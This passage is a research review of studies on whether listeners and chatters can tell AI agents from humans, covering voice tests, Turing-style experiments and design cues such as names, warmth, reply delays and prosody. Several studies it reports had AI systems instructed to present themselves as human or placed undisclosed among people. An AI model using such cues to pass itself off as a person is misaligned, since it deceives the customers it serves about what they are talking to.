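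Listeners who said they were most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Younger listeners also did better than older ones, while gender and education made little difference. Li and colleagues expect AI systems to pass as human less easily as people get used to them. This is possible, but the finding comes from comparing different people at one time, so it doesn't show anyone improving with practice. In Jones and Bergen's text-based tests, familiarity with chatbots did not consistently predict accuracy. A synthetic voice may have a recognisable sound that people can learn, whereas text from a language model with a good persona may have no equally constant feature.

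### What made the voices sound artificial

To find out why the systems failed, Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students rate the recordings on 18 dimensions. The scale ran from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like), and 3 meant no clear leaning or too little evidence.

| Category | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Meaning and habits of speech | memory consistency, logical coherence, pronunciation accuracy, switching between languages, imprecision, use of fillers, metaphor and implied meaning |
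| Delivery | rhythm, intonation, stress, auxiliary vocalisations (non-verbal sounds that express emotion) |
| Bodily traces | breathing and mouth noises, unstable pronunciation, accent |
| Persona | sycophancy (agreeing, thanking and apologising too much), written-style expression |
| Emotion | emotion in the words, emotion in the voice |

The systems scored close to humans on memory, logic and pronunciation but lagged behind on rhythm, intonation and stress. Their speech was too regular, with few pauses where a person would pause and weak or misplaced emphasis. They rarely used "um" or hedges such as "probably", and their voices lacked breathing sounds. Raters also found them too formal and too eager to agree. For example, one system called a plan to spend five days in Korea a fantastic choice. The systems expressed emotion weakly in their words and even more weakly in their voices.

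Sycophancy and a written style may stand out less in customer service than in a chat between friends, because callers expect a representative to be polite, apologise and speak in complete sentences. Callers do not expect flat intonation or misplaced stress, although a tired human representative reading from a script may have both.

A serious weakness of the ratings is that the three experts who checked them knew which speakers were machines. The experts revised 29% of the scores, by an average of two points on the five-point scale, so some of the gap between humans and machines may reflect how they expected a machine to sound. The game players' judgements do not have this problem, because nobody told them the answers beforehand.

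Li and colleagues also trained a program to predict the 18 scores from the sound and then classify the speaker as human or AI. It classified 96% of the test recordings correctly, compared with 73% for human listeners. The recordings evidently contained differences that listeners did not hear or did not know how to interpret.

### Newer voices

The nine systems came out in 2024 and 2025, and synthetic voices have since improved. *AI voices beat humans on emotion in Askable benchmark* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which 300 people compared nine text-to-speech systems with recordings from real interviews, without knowing which was which. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Voice ranked above the human recordings overall and on naturalness, where it scored 1094 to their 1062. These scores are Elo ratings, and by the usual formula a 32-point gap means listeners would choose Gemini in about 55% of direct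 comparisons.

But the test measured preference, and people can prefer a voice that they know is artificial. The human recordings came eighth for accuracy, apparently because listeners rewarded clear pronunciation. "Robotic" was still the most common complaint, made about almost every system. Text-to-speech clips also don't test listening or turn-taking, where Hume found many current systems weak. Neither Hume's test nor the one Mitchell reports repeats Li and colleagues' identity judgements with conversations from 2026, so the range of 7% to 31% describes the systems of 2025 and is probably too low for the best ones now.

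### A study in which listeners did no better than guessing

Another study from early 2026 seems to contradict Li and colleagues. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 recordings of scam-call openings to 22 Americans. Human speakers recorded eight of them, and a text-to-speech program generated the other eight from the same scripts. Listeners could answer "AI", "human" or "unsure", and only 37.5% of their answers were correct.

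Bhatti and colleagues conclude that the listeners did reliably worse than random guessing, but they counted every "unsure" as an error. Someone who guesses on some recordings and answers "unsure" on the rest will score below 50%. The results for each recording imply that between 42% and 47% of the definite answers were correct, which is close to guessing and fits the study's estimate that d′ was near zero.

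The paper also reports that listeners labelled 75% of the AI recordings as human, meaning that "human" was the most common answer for six of the eight recordings. For one of those six, only 45.5% of the answers were "human". Across all individual answers, listeners took the AI voice for a human about half the time, still far more often than the 16% for Li and colleagues' nine systems.

The recordings probably explain most of the gap. Each was 10 to 15 seconds long and contained only one voice. The AI voice never had to respond to a caller, so it couldn't answer too slowly or agree too eagerly. It also read a fixed text that the researchers had prepared, and they had checked early versions for unnatural rhythm and exaggerated emphasis. An AI agent on a live call has to produce its sentences during the call, and nobody can correct them before the caller hears them.

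The scripts also gave both kinds of speaker the same "um"s and repetitions. These made the AI voice sound more spontaneous and may have made the humans sound less so, because it is hard to read a written "um" aloud convincingly. "AI" was the most common answer for five of the eight human recordings and tied for most common on a sixth. The results for the scripted recordings in Li and colleagues' test are consistent with this, since listeners took those recordings for human more than twice as often as they did the nine systems.

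The study was also small, with 22 listeners, two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so one unusually flat human reader could change the result considerably. In other experiments, listeners have done somewhat better than chance. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes two of these. In a large one, in English and Mandarin, people spotted synthetic speech about 73% of the time. In the other, which used copies of particular people's voices, about 60% of answers were correct. Accuracy seems to depend heavily on which voices the researchers choose and what those voices say.

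In Bhatti and colleagues' study, 112 of the 315 coded remarks from listeners concerned interruptions in the speech, such as fillers, hesitations, pauses and breaths, which listeners treated as signs of a human. They also thought that expressive voices were human and that monotonous or very smooth ones were artificial. These rules failed because the AI voice also said "um" and some of the humans were monotonous. Players of *Human or Not?* made a similar mistake when they took misspelt words as proof of a human. But fillers do not always make a voice seem human. In the test that Mitchell reports, one system's pauses and filler words drew 52 complaints and no praise, and listeners often disliked hesitations that sounded as if the system was reading them out.

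Some listeners relied partly on their assumptions about who uses automated callers. One thought a recording was "definitely AI generated by that particular bank for customer services", and others assumed that banks use automated callers. These listeners may give the same answer however human the voice sounds. Many listeners were also confident without good reason, with 47% "very confident" in at least five of their 16 answers.

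### Live calls with a face

*The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) put people in a video conversation with the voice they were judging, which neither study above did. The researchers recruited 200 people for calls of about ten minutes with a "representative", which was an AI system with a synthetic face and voice. The conversations were friendly chats, mock job interviews, party planning or shared storytelling. The researchers did not tell participants that their partner was an AI, and instructed the systems to present themselves as human.

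After the call, the researchers told participants that the voice was an AI and asked how long they had taken to realise it. Of the participants, 80.5% said within ten seconds, 13% said between ten and thirty seconds, and 1% said they had never realised.

Those answers probably make people look more perceptive than they were. Once people know the truth, they can easily believe they knew all along, and admitting otherwise is a little embarrassing. The answers are also not always consistent. One participant who chose "over 5 minutes" wrote that the cues had been there "from the very beginning". The study also included no calls with real people, so it can't show how many participants would have suspected a human partner too. Still, if most participants had been fooled, the effect of hindsight would have to be very large for more than nine in ten to report noticing within half a minute.

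Participants recognised the systems mainly by visual cues. They most often mentioned unnatural movement (18%), followed by the tone and pattern of the voice (16%), facial expressions (11%) and an appearance that was too perfect (11%). Only 7% mentioned slow responses, although the systems took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, about fifteen times the usual gap in English conversation. This may be because the AI system spoke first, with a greeting that often lasted longer than ten seconds, so participants who recognised it during the greeting had not yet waited for a reply. The systems also said 46% more words than people did in about the same speaking time, which Barrington and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of hesitations.

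Participants in these video calls rated the voices as the most realistic part of the systems overall and gave the visuals the most low ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that AI output combining video, audio and text appears easier to detect than text or audio alone. Phone callers have no face to examine, so recognition should take longer than it did on the video calls, and delays should matter more once a caller has asked a question and is waiting for the answer.

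Surveys cannot supply the missing figure for real callers, because people who never found out that they had spoken to an AI cannot report it. ZDNet Korea's *상담원, 사람인 줄 알았는데 AI"…소비자 3명 중 2명은 속는다* (2026) reports that 37% of 693 Americans surveyed by the call-software vendor Invoca had once discovered that someone they thought was human was an AI.

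## Which design choices make an AI agent seem more human?

In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled how often judges picked it as the human. The persona changed many things at once, such as the model's slang, supposed age and shyness, so the test cannot show which mattered. Other experiments change one cue or a few cues and compare the ratings. In most of them, participants know they are dealing with software, so the results measure how human an AI agent seems, not whether anyone takes it for a person.

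The cues fall into four types. Identity cues, such as Emma's name, picture and stated role, present the agent as a person. Manner is how she writes, including small talk, informal wording and the empathy in her apology. Timing covers her eight-second pause, the animated dots that signal typing, and any hesitation or correction the customer can see. Conversational skill is how well each reply fits what the customer has just written.

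### Names and pictures

Recent evidence suggests that a human name and picture do little to make a chatbot seem more human. Rüth, Eifler and Schneider (2026), in *Why should I use social chatbots?*, asked 180 people, most of them psychology students, to read chats with five social chatbots, which offer companionship rather than customer service. Each chatbot had two versions, one with a popular human name and a cartoon portrait of a woman, and one with a neutral name and a schematic picture. On an anthropomorphism scale from 1 to 7, the humanlike versions averaged 3.62 and the plain ones 3.56, which was not a significant difference. Because every participant rated both versions, the estimate is fairly precise, and an effect much larger than 0.15 points would be hard to reconcile with it.

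The portraits were small and still, and participants did not take part in the chats, so a large animated face in a live conversation might have a larger effect. But one of the five chatbots scored higher than the others even though its portrait was in the same style. That chatbot gave practical advice about a house plant, so the content of the chat may have mattered more than the portrait.

An older experiment suggests the same. In *Humanizing chatbots*, Go and Sundar (2019) varied whether they introduced the agent as a human or a chatbot, whether it had a humanlike avatar or only a speech bubble, and how interactive its replies were. The more interactive replies differed only in repeating part of what the participant had just written, according to Technology Networks' *Chatbots need more chat before they become human like*. A person typed the replies in every condition, so the "chatbot"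 understood its users far better than real chatbots did at the time.

Go and Sundar (2019) found that interactive replies compensated for the lack of a face. A chatbot represented only by a speech bubble seemed less impersonal if it took up the participant's own words. Introducing the agent as human made participants expect more interactive replies, so a humanlike introduction can count against an agent that then answers in stock phrases. Araujo's *Living up to the chatbot hype* (2018) also studied design cues together with the framing of the agent.

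### Warmth and informal wording

The largest experiment on manner comes from outside customer service. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages, all knowing it was an AI.

The researchers varied two groups of cues, which they call design characteristics and conversational sociability. The design characteristics were a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), a human emoji as the chatbot's picture, colloquial wording, and replies that varied in speed and length. Without them, the chatbot had a robot emoji and gave quick, uniform, neutral replies. Conversational sociability made the chatbot warm and empathetic, and had it ask social follow-up questions and adapt to the user's style. Without it,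 the chatbot kept to facts and the task. Each participant rated one of the four resulting chatbots from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike).

Compared with the plainest version, the design changes alone raised the rating by 0.20 points and sociability alone raised it by 0.18. Together they raised it by 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52), about the sum of the two separate effects. The combined effect is about a tenth of the scale's range, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. The sociability result isolates the effect of manner fairly well, but the design result combines the effects of a name and picture with those of informal wording and variable timing. If names and pictures do as little as Rüth and colleagues found, the wording and timing probably account for most of the design effect.

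Participants rated ten attributes. Ratings of six others rose along with "humanlike", but ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not. A warmer Emma would therefore seem more like a person, but no more competent at finding the parcel.

The effect of the most humanlike version was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, although the paper's abstract describes the increase as reliable in every country. Chance may explain this better than high starting ratings, which would leave little room for an increase. With only about 100 people per version in each country, a true effect of 0.39 would miss significance more than a third of the time. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, people in Egypt and India rated the plain GPT-4o as very human, but so did Brazilians, whose ratings rose in the experiment. Japanese ratings were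 low in that survey and did not change significantly in the experiment.

Ratings differed more between countries than between chatbot designs. In the earlier survey, 1,100 people in ten countries used the same chatbot. Its average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. That gap of 0.69 is nearly twice the combined effect of all the design changes, though part of it may come from differences in how people in each country use rating scales.

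Informality can also make an agent seem less human. Players of *Human or Not?* treated misspelt words as proof of a human, but Westerman, Cross and Lindmark (2018), in *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot*, found that typos lowered perceived humanness. Their participants put prepared questions to a "chatbot" that was really a researcher. The difference in task may explain the contradiction. Someone trying to detect a machine asks whether a machine would make such a mistake, whereas someone who wants answers may see only careless work. Customers are closer to the person who wants answers.

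### Engagement and trust

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found that participants wrote more to the most humanlike version of the chatbot than to the plainest one, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The humanlike version was also wordier, though nobody had instructed it to be, so some participants may just have been matching the length of its messages.

The researchers measured trust with a game, played for real rewards, in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The most and least humanlike versions received almost the same amount (a gap of 0.002 standard deviations), and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of even 0.2 standard deviations. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust depends on whether people think the AI is capable and shares their goals, and neither belief had changed. However, participants talked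 only about everyday matters such as food. Customers who need a refund have more at stake and might respond differently to a sympathetic tone.

The averages also hide opposite reactions in different countries. Brazilians who met humanlike versions were more inclined to use the AI again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. Japanese participants were less inclined to do each of these when the chatbot had the humanlike design without the sociable manner. Perhaps a human name and casual wording seem false without a friendly manner. The researchers call these national results exploratory, and with six countries and several outcomes, a few striking differences would appear by chance.

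### Delayed replies

Software can answer in a fraction of a second, which no human typist can do, so some designers add a delay. Lufthansa did this with a chatbot called Mildred after customers complained about its instant replies.

Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018), in *Faster is Not Always Better*, tested the effect of reply delays with 79 people in a customer-service setting. One chatbot replied almost at once, while the other waited longer when its reply or the customer's message was more complex. People found the slower chatbot more human and felt more social presence with it.

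A larger laboratory experiment, reported in *Opposing Effects of Response Time* (Gnewuch et al., 2022), complicated this result. In it, 202 students in Germany received a mobile phone bill that did not suit their usage and asked a chatbot for a better plan. They knew it was a chatbot. It replied either instantly or after an average of 2.3 seconds, with the same dialogue in both cases. The table shows the students' average ratings of social presence on a scale from 1 to 7.

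| Students | Instant reply | Delayed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used one before | 4.25 | 3.74 |
| All | 3.71 | 3.76 |

The delay made almost no difference to social presence overall, because it raised it among novices and lowered it among experienced users. The researchers explain this with expectancy violations theory, which holds that people notice unexpected behaviour and try to make sense of it. Novices have only ever chatted with people, so an instant reply is unexpected and reminds them that they are talking to a machine. Experienced users know that chatbots answer at once, so they find the delay unexpected.

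Novice and experienced users rated the delayed chatbot about equally, so the pattern depends entirely on their ratings of the instant one. Only 67 students used that version, about 32 of them novices. The study also did not assign experience, and students who had already tried chatbots may have liked them more to begin with. The drop among experienced users was only just statistically significant.

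In the same experiment, some students used a chatbot that imitated a human typist by waiting longer before complex messages, as in the 2018 study, while others used one that always waited 2.3 seconds. The two groups' ratings did not differ.

If the theory is right, artificial delays should work worse now than they did in 2018. Nearly half of the students had never used a chatbot, which would be hard to find in a student sample today. But people's expectations have also changed because many now use AI systems that take time to work out an answer. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* describes an experiment in which 240 people did writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that replied after two, nine or twenty seconds. People who waited longer tended to find the answers more thoughtful. Felicia Tan, one of the two researchers, told Washington Square News (2026) that users thought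 the AI was deliberating during the pause. Deliberation is a human quality, but participants did not rate how human the chatbot seemed. A pause may now suggest a careful machine more than a person typing.

Customers can thus take the same silence for typing, thinking or a fault. Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass, in *Explaining the Wait*, suspect that studies of delay disagree because users had nothing to help them interpret it. The usual aid is a typing indicator, a row of animated dots. Kim, Shams and Kim (2025), in *From Seconds to Sentiments*, showed 214 students a video of a customer booking a hotel room with a chatbot that replied instantly, after five seconds or after twenty. Long delays made the students less satisfied, but less so when the dots appeared, apparently because the dots increased social presence. The students were watching someone else wait, so they may have been more bored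 and less worried than customers waiting for their own booking.

### Visible hesitation and corrections

A chatbot can also show its typing letter by letter, including pauses and corrections. Zhou and Hu (2024), in *Beyond Words*, built three versions of a chatbot on the same GPT-3.5 model. One typed fast and without errors, another hesitated, and a third hesitated and also fixed typos and replaced words as the user watched. Participants discussed hobbies with each version in turn. The researchers called each one a "partner" and did not say whether it was a person or a program. A mock waiting room delayed each chat by 5 to 15 seconds to make it more believable that the partner was human.

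On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the fast chatbot averaged 2.46, the hesitant one 1.73 and the self-correcting one 2.91. Hesitation alone seems to have made the chatbot look slow, while the corrections gave people a reason for the delay. A visible correction could also avoid the penalty that Westerman and colleagues found for typos, because it shows a typist who notices mistakes and cares about them.

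These findings are only suggestive, because the researchers could use data from just 11 of their 20 participants, and the differences were not significant. The comparison may also be confounded, because participants complained that the hesitant version repeated itself and missed the context, which has nothing to do with typing. All three versions used the same model, so the hesitant one may have had worse conversations by chance, or its slow typing may have made people judge its messages more harshly. One participant found even the self-correcting version's attempt to imitate a human "creepy".

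### Replies that fit the conversation

Go and Sundar's interactive replies, which repeated some of the participant's words, were a very simple form of conversational skill. Schuetzler, Grimes and Giboney (2020) studied skill more directly, in experiments where 450 people talked to chatbots of varying ability. They treated skill as a combination of tailoring replies to what the user had said and varying the wording, and later added a chatbot that tailored its replies without varying the wording. People felt more social presence, the sense that somebody is there, with the more skilled chatbots and rated them as more humanlike. The researchers argue that skill creates this sense, which then leads people to attribute human qualities to the software.

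People give similar reasons when asked an open-ended question. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked their 1,100 survey participants what, if anything, had made them feel that they were or were not talking to a human. Participants most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%), its speed (23%) and its authenticity (18%). The figures include both praise and complaints, so some of the people who mentioned speed thought the chatbot answered too fast to be human.

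Few participants mentioned the deeper qualities that questionnaires ask about. Fewer than 0.5% brought up consciousness, morality, a soul or warmth, and 5.5% brought up empathy. Yet when the same people filled in rating scales, 75% placed the chatbot towards the "conscious" end. People will evidently rate a chatbot on a quality they hadn't thought about during the conversation, which is a reason to trust their own words more than some of their ratings. Empathy may still have an effect, since the sociable manner raised ratings in the experiment and people can respond to a cue without thinking to mention it.

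Real customers can respond very differently to the same design. Rapp, Boldi and colleagues (2023), in *How Do People Ascribe Humanness to Chatbots?*, read 1,060 conversations from September 2019 between customers of the Italian telephone company TIM and its chatbot, Angie. Angie had few human cues beyond a name and a still, manga-style face, and introduced itself as a virtual assistant. The researchers used customers' choice of pronoun as a clue to how they regarded the chatbot, because Italian has several words for "you".

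Some customers used the formal "lei", greeted Angie and explained their problem at length, as they would to an unfamiliar employee. Those who used the familiar "tu" tended to be brief and bossy. Others used the plural "voi" in long, formal complaints that seemed to address the company as a whole. A fourth group used no courtesies and typed something close to a search query. Rapp and colleagues interpret these as different degrees and kinds of humanness. They grant that customers may have picked the easiest way to make a request, and claim only that people behaved as if they saw Angie in these ways.

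Every customer met the same Angie, so her design cannot explain the differences. The researchers trace them to what customers thought they were doing, such as filling in a complaint form or talking to a representative, and to whether Angie could do what they needed. Customers also changed their approach within a conversation. Angie was weakest in conversational skill. Whenever she failed to interpret a request, she used the same sentence to ask for it in simpler words. One customer who wanted emergency phone credit kept rewording the request slightly and kept getting stock apologies. Rapp and colleagues think this word-for-word repetition made her seem less human, which agrees with Schuetzler and colleagues' decision to count varied wording as part of conversational skill.

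### How far the ratings moved

The experiments used scales of different lengths, so the table gives each change as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores.

| Change to the chatbot | Study | Rating | Difference | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human name and portrait | Rüth and colleagues | anthropomorphism, 1–7 | +0.06 (not significant) | 1% |
| Name, emoji, informal wording, varied timing | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | humanlike, 1–5 | +0.20 | 5% |
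| Warmth, empathy, follow-up questions | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | humanlike, 1–5 | +0.18 | 5% |
| Both of these groups of changes | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | humanlike, 1–5 | +0.39 | 10% |
| 2.3-second delay, novices | Gnewuch and colleagues (2022) | social presence, 1–7 | +0.68 | 11% |
| 2.3-second delay, experienced users | Gnewuch and colleagues (2022) | social presence, 1–7 | −0.51 | −9% |
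| Hesitation and self-correction | Zhou and Hu | human-likeness, 1–5 | +0.45 (not significant) | 11% |

A sociable manner has the best evidence, from a large experiment with live conversations, but on its own it raised ratings by only a twentieth of the scale. Conversational skill has also raised ratings, and users talk about it more than any other type of cue. However, the experiments on it predate current language models, which routinely tailor and vary their replies. Most companies' AI agents now have the skill that set the best chatbots apart in 2020, so it may no longer distinguish one agent from another.

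Timing can change ratings as much as any other cue, but whether it raises or lowers them depends on the customer, and a company seldom knows which kind of customer it has. Names and portraits alone have shown no reliable effect. Even the full set of changes that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made raised the average rating by only 0.39 points, the same as if about four users in ten had moved up by one point and the rest had not changed.

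## Do human-likeness ratings follow measurable features of the conversation?

Experiments that change one or a few cues have moved human-likeness ratings by at most about a tenth of the scale. But real conversations differ in dozens of ways, and these experiments don't show which of those differences people use to judge human-likeness. Researchers can find out by measuring the features of many conversations and checking which features correlate with people's judgements. If some of the conversations are with human agents, researchers can also check whether those features actually distinguish humans from machines.

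### The lens model

The usual framework for this work is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, illustrate it with weather forecasting. A forecaster can't see tomorrow's weather, so she infers it from imperfect cues such as today's temperature. The cues are the lens through which she views tomorrow's weather. Similarly, a caller can't observe whether Emma is a person and has to infer it from her pauses, pitch and wording.

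A cue's ecological validity is how strongly it relates to the truth, in this case whether the agent is human. Its utilisation is how strongly it relates to people's judgements. Achievement is how well the judgements match the truth.

A cue can be valid even if customers do not use it. If human representatives often mistype and Emma never does, typos distinguish the two, but only for customers who notice them. Customers can also rely on an invalid cue, such as a friendly greeting that they take as a sign of a person although the software writes the same one. They can even take a valid cue as evidence of the opposite, for instance by blaming a human representative's typos on faulty software. A judgement can therefore follow measured behaviour closely and still be wrong.

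The lens model equation, which dates from the 1960s, combines these quantities. If the measured cues account for everything that judgements and truth have in common, it reduces to

achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here Rₑ is how well the cues together predict the truth, and Rₛ is how well they predict people's judgements. G is the correlation between those two predictions, which is high when people weight the cues correctly. Suppose the cues predict the truth well (Rₑ = 0.9), but customers apply their rules inconsistently (Rₛ = 0.4) and many of the rules are wrong (G = 0.5). Achievement is then only 0.18. Correcting every rule would raise it to 0.36, but no higher, because customers would still apply the rules inconsistently.

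Human-likeness ratings fit the model less well than identity judgements do, because an agent has no true human-likeness score to compare them with. Researchers can still measure utilisation, which shows whether ratings follow behaviour. To learn whether the same behaviour distinguishes humans from agents, they also need recordings of humans.

Asking people which cues they used is a poor substitute for measuring which cues predict their judgements. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which applies the lens model to how people judge AI responses, notes that people have real but only partial insight into their own judgements. When the cues they report don't match the cues that predict their judgements, they may lack insight or judge inconsistently, or the researchers may have measured something other than what people had in mind.

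### The same replies in different voices

The closest test in customer service comes from *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers began with 120 short replies that actors had improvised as customer-service representatives in role-played calls to banks, airlines, restaurants and other businesses. Six commercial text-to-speech systems, each using eight voices, then spoke the same replies, and the researchers filtered every recording to sound like a phone call. The words in each comparison were identical, so listeners could choose only by the voice and its delivery.

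Listeners heard the customer's last remark and then two versions of the reply. Half of the listeners chose the version that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the one they would prefer to talk to. In the first study, both versions were synthetic, and 455 listeners made 13,649 choices. In the second, one version was the actor's original recording, and 199 other listeners made 5,868 choices. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether a voice was human.

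To rank the systems, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each system a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how often listeners choose one system over the other:

log-odds of choosing A over B = strength of A − strength of B

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Listeners judged Rime's system more human than an average system 68% of the time. The odds are 0.68 ÷ 0.32, or about 2.1 to 1, and the logarithm of that is 0.75. If the average system has a strength of zero, Rime's strength is 0.75. Listeners judged Google's system more human than an average one 33% of the time, which gives it a strength of −0.71. The two strengths differ by 1.46, so the model predicts that listeners would judge Rime more human than Google in about 81% of direct comparisons. The full model also accounts for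 each listener's tastes and habits, such as favouring whichever voice comes first, and for differences between voices and between individual recordings.

The systems ranked differently when listeners were asked whom they would rather talk to instead of which voice sounded more human. Rime fell from 68% to 49%, and Google rose from 33% to 49%. The gap between synthetic and human speech was also smaller for preference. Listeners judged the system more human than the actor in 19% of trials, and every system did reliably worse than the actors. But they preferred to talk to the system in 36% of trials, and they chose Cartesia, the most preferred system, about as often as the actor (49%).

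Listeners' choices also depended heavily on the individual voice. Voices within a system differed 0.82 times as much as the systems did on human-likeness, and 0.73 times as much on preference. On human-likeness, Google's eight voices hardly differed, while Deepgram's differed most, with a standard deviation of 0.84 in log-odds. Listeners chose a typical Deepgram voice over an average system 55% of the time. Given that spread, they would choose a Deepgram voice one standard deviation above the typical one about 74% of the time, and one standard deviation below it about 35%. A company that tests one voice from each supplier could therefore pick the wrong supplier.

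### Software that scores naturalness

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers often rely on software that predicts how natural people will find a recording. Girard and colleagues checked three such programs, UTMOS, UTMOSv2 and NISQA, which are all neural networks trained on listeners' ratings of speech.

UTMOS, UTMOSv2 and NISQA scores could not replace listeners' judgements. When listeners compared two synthetic recordings, they were less likely to judge the one with the higher UTMOS or UTMOSv2 score more human. NISQA scores had no reliable relation to human-likeness, and none of the three programs predicted which voice listeners preferred. All three also scored the actors below all six systems, although listeners judged the actors the most human.

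The programs failed in the same ways on unfiltered recordings, so the telephone filter did not cause this. A likelier explanation is that the programs learned largely from older synthetic speech, in which the smoothest and clearest recordings were usually the most natural. Commercial voices are now nearly all smooth and clear, and a person improvising a reply is less so. If that is right, a high score is now a sign of a machine, because the programs still rate smooth, clear speech as natural while listeners correctly hear it as synthetic.

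### Pace, pauses and pitch

The researchers also measured seven simpler features of the synthetic recordings: speaking rate, pauses between clauses, pauses within clauses, the lengthening of sounds before a pause, variation in pitch, the rise or fall in pitch on the last word, and variation in how strongly words stand out.

On both questions, listeners favoured faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses. Those who chose whom to talk to also favoured more varied pitch and a steeper fall in pitch at the end. Only the effect of pitch variation differed reliably between the two questions. These links held among recordings from the same system, so they don't merely reflect one good system that talks fast.

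The result for pauses seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose raters heard too few pauses in AI speech, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. Those raters scored the rhythm of whole conversations, as one of 18 dimensions, while Girard and colleagues counted silences of at least a fifth of a second at punctuation marks. A program that reads a transcript may pause at every comma, even where a person would not, and still fail to pause where a person would stop to think.

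The analysis of prosody measures utilisation, in the lens model's terms, but not validity. It covered only synthetic recordings, so it does not show that the actors spoke faster or paused less than the systems. It also does not prove that speeding up a voice would make it seem more human, since fast voices may share some other quality that listeners like.

The replies were also only 8 to 30 words long. Listeners never had to wait for an answer or talk over the agent, and the words came from people rather than a language model. Employees who have been taking calls all day may sound flatter than actors, which would narrow the gap between humans and machines.

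Differences in delivery may matter less over a whole conversation. In *Designing Style Matching Conversational Agents* (2019), Aneja, McDuff and colleagues built a voice assistant that adapted its pace, pitch, loudness and wording to the user. People who talked to it for 15 to 20 minutes did not rate it significantly more human than others rated a version that did not adapt. But only 30 people took part, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

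### The cues people use to spot AI writing

Researchers have compared features of a text with both readers' judgements of who wrote it and who actually did. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether profiles were written by a person or generated by AI. The human profiles came from Airbnb, a dating site and a site for freelancers. The AI profiles came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, now very old models, so the study is more useful as evidence about people's habits in judging text than about their accuracy today.

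In the three main experiments, participants were right only 50% to 52% of the time. Neither bonus payments for accuracy nor feedback after every answer helped. But participants agreed with one another slightly more often than expected by chance, so they must have shared some rules. To identify these rules, the researchers related features of each profile to both the participants' judgements and the correct answers.

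The table gives some of the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that profiles with more of the feature had higher odds of being judged AI, or of actually being AI, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds.

| Feature of the profile | Judged to be AI | Really AI | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 | right |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 | right |
| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 | right |
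| Grammatical mistakes | 1.05 | 0.85 | backwards |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 | backwards |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 | backwards |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 | backwards |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (not significant) | unfounded |
| Words about family | 0.91 | 1.01 (not significant) | unfounded |

Participants made too little use of even the good cues. Repetition was the strongest sign of AI in the table, but it barely affected their judgements. A rule was tested that labelled a profile as AI if at least a third of a separate group of readers had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. It was right 58.8% of the time, so participants would have done somewhat better with these two cues than with the mixture they used.

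Jakesch and colleagues then tested whether they had found the right rules by training programs on participants' judgements and using them to select the AI profiles that people should find most human. New participants judged these profiles to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people. The slangy persona in Jones and Bergen's Turing test probably worked in a similar way.

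### The same test in live chat

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, made a similar comparison in live conversations during teamwork exercises, not customer service. In groups of three, 786 people chatted while they ranked survival items, discussed an ethical dilemma or wrote a story. In some groups, one or two of the members were undisclosed AI systems.

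Afterwards, participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they were not sure. They answered "human" for 52% of the AI teammates and 56% of the human ones. Their sensitivity to the difference between human and AI teammates (d′) was 0.12, which does not differ reliably from zero.

The researchers measured each teammate's reply times and wording from the chat logs and used them to predict participants' judgements and the teammates' true identity. They measured the accuracy of these predictions with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features are no help and approaches 1 if they predict perfectly. It was 0.692 for true identity but only 0.018 for the judgements. Features that were very useful for telling humans from machines therefore had almost no relation to participants' judgements.

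The few links found concerned speed and style. Participants were less likely to judge a teammate to be AI if it replied slowly or wrote in a conversational style. Style misled them, because conversational wording was more typical of the AI teammates. In participants' explanations of their judgements, words such as "fast", "quick" and "script" were typical of those who suspected AI. But about 60% of all comments were general remarks about how human or fluent the teammate seemed.

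Participants may have responded to their teammates' behaviour despite the low figure of 0.018, because the features were averaged over a whole conversation, and one strange sentence can decide a judgement without changing an average. But if participants had reacted to strange sentences that only an AI would write, they would have identified the AI teammates more often than they did.

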